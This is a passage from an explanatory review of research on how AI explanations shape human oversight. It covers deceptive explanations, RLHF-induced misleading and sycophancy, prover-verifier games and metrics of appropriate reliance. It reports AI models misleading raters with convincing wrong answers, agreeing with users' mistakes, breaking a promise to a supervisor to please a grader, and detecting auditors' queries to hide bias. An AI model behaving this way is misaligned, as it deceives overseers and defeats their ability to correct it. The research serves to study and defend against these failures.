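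The students applied a sensible standard to a false account, so their trust was unwarranted.

### Arguments for false headlines

An explanation of a single answer can mislead by arguing for something untrue. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also read a reason for each, written by GPT-3, now a very old model.

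The table gives people's average belief in the headlines, calculated from the coefficients that Danry and colleagues report.

| AI's verdict | False headline, verdict only | False headline, with explanation | True headline, verdict only | True headline, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.68 | 1.61 | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong verdicts themselves. They raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction in both cases. (The paper gives larger figures for this step, 0.32 and 0.72, but they are interaction terms from the regression and not changes in belief.)

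When people saw only wrong verdicts, they still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones. The extra quarter of a point from the explanations was enough to make the false headlines more believable than the true ones. Even then, people leaned towards disbelieving the false headlines, rating them below the midpoint of 3 on average.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. They measured persuasiveness by how far people moved their ratings in either direction. For true headlines, people moved by 0.94 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one, and the pattern for false headlines was similar. But if people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, as seems likely, an honest explanation had less room to change them. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. The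 experiment better supports the narrower claim that a false explanation does more harm than a false verdict alone.

Even the narrower claim doesn't hold for every kind of statement. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), covers 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it includes a second set of participants who judged trivia, such as whether an aeroplane's black box is black. On trivia, a wrong verdict without an explanation moved people's ratings by more than a point, and adding an explanation had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less convincing.

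### Arguments for wrong exam answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested longer arguments from a newer model. Each of their 205 participants read 40 answers to multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from medicine to law. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and each came with an explanation from a language model told to defend it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and picked the main reason for their rating.

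| Main reason for the rating | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| General attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 |

People cited the explanation as the reason for their level of trust about 65 percent of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in trust runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so any true difference is probably small.

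When people relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers much more than wrong ones. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge can protect people from misleading explanations. But these people trusted wrong answers about as much as people who relied on the explanation did (4.47 compared with 4.53), and their whole advantage came from trusting right answers more. Participants also chose their reason separately for each answer, so someone who recognised a right answer would naturally credit their own knowledge. The result doesn't show that telling people to ignore the explanations and rely on what they know would help them do better.

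On easy questions, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones (an average of 4.98 versus 3.69). On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.73 versus 4.53). This agrees with the experiments on ordinary explanations, in which people who couldn't judge the matter themselves were the easiest to mislead.

The study can't show how much the deliberate persuasion contributed, because no group saw the wrong answers with ordinary explanations or with none. A model that makes an unintentional mistake and explains it in the usual way might get the same 4.53. Ordinary explanations may be persuasive enough for that, judging by the medical students who followed GPT-4o's mistaken reasoning.

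The ratings are also only indirect evidence of how an overseer would decide. Participants reported their trust but never had to accept or reject an answer. In the sample question that Fan and colleagues print, participants rate how much they trust the explanation, not the answer, so some may have been rating how well the argument was written. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, and most overseers would stop using a system with that error rate.

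### What knowledge and logic can catch

Knowing the answer to a question protects people well against a false argument about it, but general knowledge of the field may not. In the headline experiment, people who rated their own knowledge higher gave slightly lower ratings to false headlines that the AI called true. Each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge was associated with a rating 0.16 points lower when people saw only the verdict, but just 0.05 points lower when they also read an explanation. However, self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of what people know, and the experienced physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues did resist convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses.

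Expertise is less useful against a false account of a whole system. The law students knew which factors a bail model ought to use, and the misleading explanations matched what they knew. They could not have learned from their legal training which factors the model actually used.

Checking an explanation's logic helps in some cases. Danry and colleagues sorted their explanations by whether the verdict would follow if everything in the explanation were true. Deceptive explanations that failed this test were less convincing than those that passed it when the headline was false, but the difference was not significant when the headline was true. One explanation that failed the test dismissed a true headline about a president's falling approval ratings because a conservative group had paid for the poll, which would not make the headline false.

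Checking the logic of an argument won't reveal a false premise if the conclusion follows from it. In another explanation, the AI dismissed a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland by stating that he had never visited troops there. The conclusion follows from that statement, so readers can find the error only by looking up the visit. Current models probably make fewer logical errors than GPT-3, so checking the logic may now catch fewer misleading explanations than it did in the experiment.

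To catch a false premise, the overseer needs evidence that the deceiver doesn't control. Fan and colleagues propose having software check every figure and citation in an explanation and mark those it can't verify, though they did not test this. Khan and colleagues' debate experiments offer some indirect support, because their judges relied on software that confirmed which quotations came from the story.

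### Independent access to the system

People can guard against a false account of a whole system by examining the system directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining law students explore the bail model through an interactive tool, where they could ask, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. One of the six would have trusted the model, compared with 88 percent of the students who read the most misleading explanation. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and these six had been asked earlier which facts a model should leave out, so they probably knew what to look for. The tool also gave accurate answers, which a dishonest seller's tool might not.

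In the loan example, an auditor with access to the model could submit the same application twice and change only whether the applicant is an immigrant. If the decision changes, the bank's explanation is false. This works even if all the real immigrant applicants have short credit histories, because the auditor can invent one with a long credit history.

But invented applicants may look unusual, which can make the test detectable. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes work by Slack and colleagues in which a biased model detected an auditor's queries and used a harmless substitute model to answer them. The auditor would then get an accurate explanation of the substitute, which never decides a real case. The review also cites a proof that detecting some forms of fairwashing is computationally intractable in the worst case.

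An auditor can avoid artificial queries by studying decisions that the model has already made about real people, but the company may then choose which decisions to show. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which a selected sample looked fair while staying close to the biased data it came from, and compares auditing to an arms race. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

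Access is therefore most useful when the auditor chooses the cases and can compare the model's answers in the audit with the decisions it makes in actual use. The bank's full records would include the 10 immigrants with long credit histories whom the model refused and the 10 other applicants with short histories whom it accepted. A random sample of 100 records would miss all 20 about 12 percent of the time, while a sample the bank picked could miss them every time.

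## How training for approval can make explanations persuasive

Explanations can become misleading without anyone intending it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots to give answers that people approve of. If people approve of convincing explanations whether or not the answer is right, this training also makes explanations of wrong answers more convincing.

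### From ratings to explanations

The training starts with a model that already writes fluent answers. It answers each of many questions several times, and people rate the answers or pick the better of two. Collecting enough ratings by hand would take too long, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the first model over many rounds to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

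Raters usually don't know for certain which answers are right, so training rewards correctness only as far as it affects their ratings. It also rewards anything else that raises those ratings.

Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, and raters see its answers with either plain or polished explanations:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong answers approved | 40% | 70% |
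| All answers approved | 68% | 80.5% |
| Answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Approved answers that are right | 82% | 74% |

The overall approval rates are

plain: 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 40 = 68 percent

polished: 0.70 × 85 + 0.30 × 70 = 80.5 percent

A developer who tracks only approval sees a gain of 12.5 points, but 9 of those points come from approvals of wrong answers, and accuracy hasn't changed. The raters' sensitivity (d′) has dropped from 1.09 to 0.51. Raters approve only 80 percent of right answers with plain explanations, so the model could not reach 80.5 percent approval with plain explanations even if it got every question right.

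Polished explanations also weaken the incentive to be right. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by 0.4 points when explanations are plain (0.80 − 0.40), but by only 0.15 points when they are polished (0.85 − 0.70).

### How a cue loses its value

Raters can cause this problem even when they respond to a cue that is evidence of a right answer. Suppose 60 percent of a model's right answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones include a worked check of the result. A right answer is then four times as likely as a wrong one to include a check (a likelihood ratio of 4), so raters have good reason to prefer answers with one.

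Now let the model write N drafts for each question, all defending the same answer, and let the developers keep a draft with a check whenever there is one. If a single draft includes a check with probability p, the chance that at least one of the N drafts does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Drafts per question | Right answers with a check | Wrong answers with a check | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an answer with a check is right |
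|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 90% |
| 4 | 97% | 48% | 2.0 | 83% |
| 16 | 100% | 93% | 1.1 | 72% |

With 16 drafts, the check provides almost no evidence, but an overseer who learned from the original model how much to rely on such checks will still become 90 percent confident when she sees one.

The example assumes that all drafts for a question reach the same answer. If some are right and others wrong, preferring drafts with a check also favours right answers, so accuracy improves. The check stops being a useful cue mainly on questions that the model consistently gets wrong, because selecting among those drafts can change only the explanation.

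### Sycophancy

The best-studied side effect of approval training is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. This is a particular problem for overseers because people judge an AI's reasoning partly by whether it fits what they already believe, and a sycophantic model offers reasons that do.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. In a simple case of their model, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake earns one reward and every answer that corrects it earns another:

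odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × gap)

The gap is the reward for agreeing with a mistake minus the reward for correcting it, and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time before training and the gap is 1. Training raises this to 40 percent if β is 1 and to 65 percent if β is 2. If the gap is −1 and β is 1, the rate falls to 8 percent. If the model never agrees with the mistake before training, the rate stays at zero.

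Rewards normally vary both among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct the user, and strong training gives most weight to the answers with the highest rewards. A few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can therefore make a model more sycophantic, even if corrections earn more on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took factual questions and added hints that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most of them. Picking the best-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored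 higher and less common on the rest.

The bias probably starts with the raters. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters may like a supportive tone, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when users rate answers to their own questions.

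They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It penalizes answers that agree with a false claim, and in the simple case above, the penalty equals the gap. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its errors harder for people to catch. They used two small models, both now very old. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithm problems.

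For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate people in a pilot who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

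The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Change in approval | Incorrect judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
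|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from story judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a harder mix of questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, readers choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

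Before training, the story model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote after training, whereas before training they typically failed the first. They were also harder to read after training, so the students relied more on tests. Carelessness doesn't explain the students' errors, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

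Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these programs. A method that detects deliberate deception may therefore miss misleading answers that emerge from ordinary training.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question whether this training was ordinary. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that it cut off each story after a few hundred words. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran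 the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

They then repaired the experiment with the general reward model by giving both models the full story, switching to a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

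Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice. The programming experiment had the same fault to a lesser degree, with roughly 30 percent of the problem descriptions cut short.

The critique doesn't change the finding that people in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the story model had almost no way to earn more reward by being right. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what approval training does when a model can earn more reward only by being more persuasive, but weak evidence about training that can also make the model more accurate. The repaired model was still wrong 28 percent of the time, and Chandna and colleagues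 did not test whether people found those errors more convincing than before. Training may still resemble the original experiment on questions that are too hard for both the model and its raters.

### Models that aim at the grader

Approval training can make a model persuasive even if the model has no idea that raters exist, because the training makes highly rated answers more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

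A reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. A model that follows the grader will behave differently in the two cases.

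They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. What the model had learned about the grader therefore affected its honesty much more in the late version than in the early one.

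Højmark and colleagues did not test explanations on people or measure how persuasive the models were. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. A reward-seeking model would plausibly write persuasive explanations if it believed that raters rewarded them, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

In the study's tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. At least some of these actions therefore came without any stated reasoning about the grader, so an overseer who relied on the reasoning trace would have missed the motive.

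### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can avoid rewarding persuasion by having a program score the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, points out that flattery can't raise the score from a program that runs tests, as it can with a learned scorer. But this works only for tasks with a checkable result, such as a maths problem with a known answer, which excludes most open-ended requests.

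The check must also be thorough. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a program already determined the reward, but it ran only two easy tests, and the model's errors became harder to catch. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not keep its explanations readable, even if the answers are checked perfectly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

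*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that rewarding right answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning contributed to them or that a reader can verify it. Both qualities improved when supervised training came before training on rewards. Without such measures, an overseer may lose the means to recognise a model's errors even as the model gives more right answers.

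### Explanations that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to make solutions easier to check. They first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model then wrote solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process, so the verifier became harder to fool.

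Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and more of them were correct. However, the model was less accurate than the one rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Rewarding the large model for convincing the verifier was safe only when it was also rewarded for correctness. In a separate experiment, it was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which amounts to training for approval with an artificial rater. With small verifiers, the large model's accuracy on the training problems eventually fell below 20 percent. Verifiers that had trained on earlier attempts to fool them generally took longer to fool.

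The method has been shown to help people only with school maths, and it needs a known answer for every training problem. The verifier's size also matters. Training worked with a verifier a thousandth the size of the large model, but became unstable with one a tenth of that size. When the verifier was the same size as the large model, the solutions were hard to read.

The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), researchers left the model that solves the problem unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite the first model's solutions in a checkable form. This made the solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured the benefit with human readers.

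### Help for raters

If raters caught more errors, persuasive wrong answers would earn less reward. In the example at the start of this section, suppose critiques reduced approval of polished wrong answers from 70 to 40 percent and left approval of right ones at 85. Polish would then raise overall approval by only 3.5 points, all from higher approval of right answers. Each extra point of accuracy would raise approval by 0.45 points, three times as much as without critiques.

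*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code. Contractors hid bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and CriticGPT found many more of them than experienced contractors did when they reviewed the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

CriticGPT reported some bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The experiments measured the quality of the critiques but did not test whether a model trained on the improved ratings would mislead people less.

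CriticGPT also learned from human ratings, so it could have learned to sound convincing. This risk was smaller because the contractors who rated a critique had usually put a bug in the code themselves and could see whether the critique had found it. Without a known error to look for, raters may reward a critique that only sounds perceptive, as they may with any other answer.

Help can also make raters defer to the AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the risk that raters will always accept an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation. On questions where the AI had low confidence, participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

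*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of help for people checking the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. It focused on 280 sentences for which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw it with its reasoning and evidence were 86 percent accurate, versus 71 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help.

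Showing raters only search results and selected quotations, without the AI's argument, made their judgements more accurate overall. It raised accuracy from 71 to 79 percent when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong (64 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without help). This matters because approval training depends on accurate judgements from raters.

After the raters had gained practice, their accuracy without help rose from 75 to 83 percent on the full set of sentences, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the uncertain ones. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting the help to the raters' skill.

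## Tests that separate warranted from unwarranted trust

A team that adds explanations to an AI system needs to know whether overseers now judge the system's answers more accurately or only accept more of them. The usual measures often give conflicting results, and none of them shows why people trust the AI. Trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so the most direct tests change the AI or its explanations and check whether trust changes too.

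### What the usual measures miss

The made-up overseer who judged 100 answers, 70 of them right, looks better or worse with explanations depending on the measure:

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (answers accepted) | 64% | 87% | More reliance |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 69% | Better |
| False trust (accepted answers that are wrong) | 23% | 28% | Worse |
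| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.52 | 0.44 | About the same |
| Leniency (c) | −0.26 | −1.06 | Much more lenient |

Instead of these tests, many researchers would ask the overseer how much she trusts the AI. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. But people's answers are only a rough guide to what they do. Sun found a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

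People can also be more confident in a model without following it more closely. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In their first experiment, people were more confident in a simple model whose formula they could see than in a complex one whose workings they couldn't see, but they followed both equally closely.

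The agreement rate does measure behaviour, but it leaves out whether the accepted answers were right. It also counts answers that the overseer would have given anyway. For numerical estimates, researchers can solve the second problem by measuring the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

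If someone first prices an apartment at $800,000, sees the AI's estimate of $1 million and settles on $900,000, they give the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is the same whether the AI's estimate was accurate or far off.

False trust, which Palod and colleagues used in their study of exam problems, takes correctness into account but depends on the AI's error rate, e:

false trust = eF / [eF + (1 − e)H]

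H and F are the shares of right and wrong answers the overseer accepts. If she accepts 75 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, her false trust is 40 percent with an AI that is wrong half the time and 7 percent with one that is wrong a tenth of the time, even though her judgement is equally good in both cases. False trust also doesn't count the right answers she rejects, so a person could keep it low by accepting almost nothing.

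Overall accuracy has the opposite weakness, because people can score well by accepting everything from an AI that is usually right. Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reported overall accuracy, more than any other measure. Scores for "appropriate reliance" can have the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) than without them (40.0 percent). The study warns against taking the higher score as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

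Reporting sensitivity and leniency together avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't show where an overseer's sensitivity comes from. An expert who ignores every explanation and works from her own knowledge may have a high d′, so researchers need to compare her judgements with and without explanations.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with the expert's own knowledge differently. They have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first count towards their two measures:

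relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 percent. The change in relative self-reliance, from 72 to 69 percent, was not significant. The data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that people weren't simply following the AI more often. Switching to the AI's right answers rose by 9 points and switching to its wrong ones by 2, and the 7-point difference between those increases has a standard error of about 6.

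Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can each mislead if researchers report only one of them. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only marked important features. But they also produced lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, which suggests that people had become more lenient.

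The two measures also exclude every case where the overseer and the AI make the same mistake, and those are the errors she is least likely to catch. Asking people for their own answer first also changes the task, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may make them rely on the AI less.

### When accepting everything is the best policy

Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI is right more often than its overseer, and she can't tell its mistakes from its right answers, she would do best to follow it every time. Each override would be more likely to introduce an error than to remove one, so a high acceptance rate is not a fault in itself.

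*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an ideally rational person as the benchmark for the overseer. This person sees the case, the overseer's answer and the AI's answer, and picks the answer more likely to lead to a good outcome.

In this example, an overseer and an AI disagree on 400 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right in each. The AI is right in 250 of the 300 cases with printed documents, but in only 30 of the 100 with handwritten ones. Always following the AI gives 280 correct decisions and never following it gives 120, so the baseline is 280. The rational person follows the AI on printed documents and the overseer on handwritten ones, which gives a benchmark of 250 + 70 = 320 correct decisions. The 40 extra correct decisions are the most that anyone can gain by combining the AI's and the overseer's judgments.

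Guo and colleagues then divide an overseer's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible score at her acceptance rate) / 40

discrimination loss = (best possible score at her acceptance rate − her actual score) / 40

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. Here are three overseers:

| Overseer | Times she follows the AI | Correct | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
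|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 400 | 280 | 280 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Accepts three quarters at random | 300 | 240 | 320 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Accepts 270 printed, 30 handwritten | 300 | 288 | 320 | 0 | 0.8 |

The overseer who accepts three quarters at random follows the AI exactly as often as the rational person, yet has the worst score. If an overseer's losses add up to more than 1, she would do better to accept everything. But then the organisation could remove her without making its decisions worse, so she isn't providing any oversight.

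Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. They found that participants would have done better by always following the AI, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Even a rational person would have gained very little by also using the participants' own answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing whether people and AI do better together than apart.

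They also reanalysed the law school admission questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI somewhat too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so an explanation that only made participants more cautious would have helped very little.

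The size of the discrimination loss is less certain. When the cases are long texts, almost every one is unique, so nobody can estimate how often the AI is right on identical cases. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues give the rational person the benefit of hindsight, which sets the benchmark too high and counts some unforeseeable errors as failures of judgement. They report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

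In this framework, explanations don't help the rational person, because they derive from the case and the AI's answer, which she already has. They can only help real people notice information they already have but may have missed. This assumption is reasonable for a heat map, but a language model's explanation may also contain facts the overseer doesn't know.

### Making the model better or worse

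All of these measures describe how well an overseer relies on an AI. To test whether the AI's trustworthiness causes her trust, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring her trust, changing how trustworthy the model is, and measuring her trust again. Researchers might make the model worse, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. A larger change in trust indicates that more of the trust was warranted.

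The protocol needs a control group, because trust can drift for other reasons. Suppose overseers give an AI's answers an average probability of 85 percent. Researchers secretly replace it with a version that is right 60 percent of the time instead of 90, and the average falls to 75 percent. In a control group that keeps the original version, it falls to 82. The response to the change is

(85 − 75) − (85 − 82) = 7 points

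So trust did respond, but by 7 points to a 30-point drop in accuracy.

If trust falls when the model gets worse, that doesn't show that the explanations caused the fall. People who learn the right answer after each case will trust a worse model less because of its record. Their trust is warranted, but it would be warranted without explanations too. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers should withhold the right answers and run the protocol both with and without explanations. If trust falls by 7 points with explanations and 2 points without, the explanations helped people notice that the model had become worse.

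Improving the model for some participants is also worthwhile, because people who become warier after any noticeable change will pass the test when the model gets worse but fail it when the model gets better.

Papenmeier and colleagues came close to this protocol by varying the accuracy of their tweet classifier between groups. But their participants could easily judge the tweets themselves, so the experiment is a poor guide to overseers who depend on the explanation. In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues wrote that methods for testing whether trust is warranted were underdeveloped.

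The protocol can also give a reassuring result when oversight is poor. Average trust may fall by the right amount even though the overseer cannot tell which answers to reject. A deliberate 30-point drop is also much easier to notice than the small changes from a typical update.

### Planted errors

Researchers can test whether overseers' trust in individual answers is warranted by including some answers that the researchers know are wrong. If explanations are useful, overseers who see them should reject more of the wrong answers than overseers who don't, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

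Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people correct its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Everyone saw the same New York apartments and the same predicted prices, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula could have worked out why the price was too high, yet they corrected it less than people who couldn't see the formula. The result was the same when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

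In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, where people didn't price the apartments first, and disappeared again when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment, which would mean the formula did harm without persuading anyone.

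The result of such a test depends heavily on which error is planted. The first two experiments also included a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and found no significant difference there in how far people departed from the model's price. A team that had planted only that error would have missed the problem.

Errors that researchers invent may be easier to find than a model's own. If researchers change an answer but keep the sound explanation that came with it, the two no longer match, and a careful reader will notice. When a language model makes its own mistake, it usually writes an explanation that supports the mistake. Real errors from the model's past work, with their original explanations, are therefore a better test.

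An explanation can be flawed even when the answer is right. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that treats errors in the explanation separately from errors in the answer. A test can do the same by pairing both right and wrong answers with sound and flawed explanations. If overseers reject flawed explanations equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, they are reading carefully, but how much this helps them depends on how often flaws accompany wrong answers in the model's real work.

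### Placebo controls and swapped explanations

When a study compares real explanations with no explanation, a difference in acceptance could come from the content of the explanation or just from the presence of one. A placebo explanation of the same length and style separates these causes. If the placebo raises acceptance as much as the real explanation does, the content made no difference.

In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, some people saw the AI's verdict with a random heat map over the text as a placebo. By Guo and colleagues' account, they followed the AI more often and were more accurate than people who saw only the verdict. The real heat map increased both further. The random map contained no information about the review, so it probably raised accuracy only by making people defer to an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Without the placebo, researchers would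 have attributed the whole improvement to the content of the real map.

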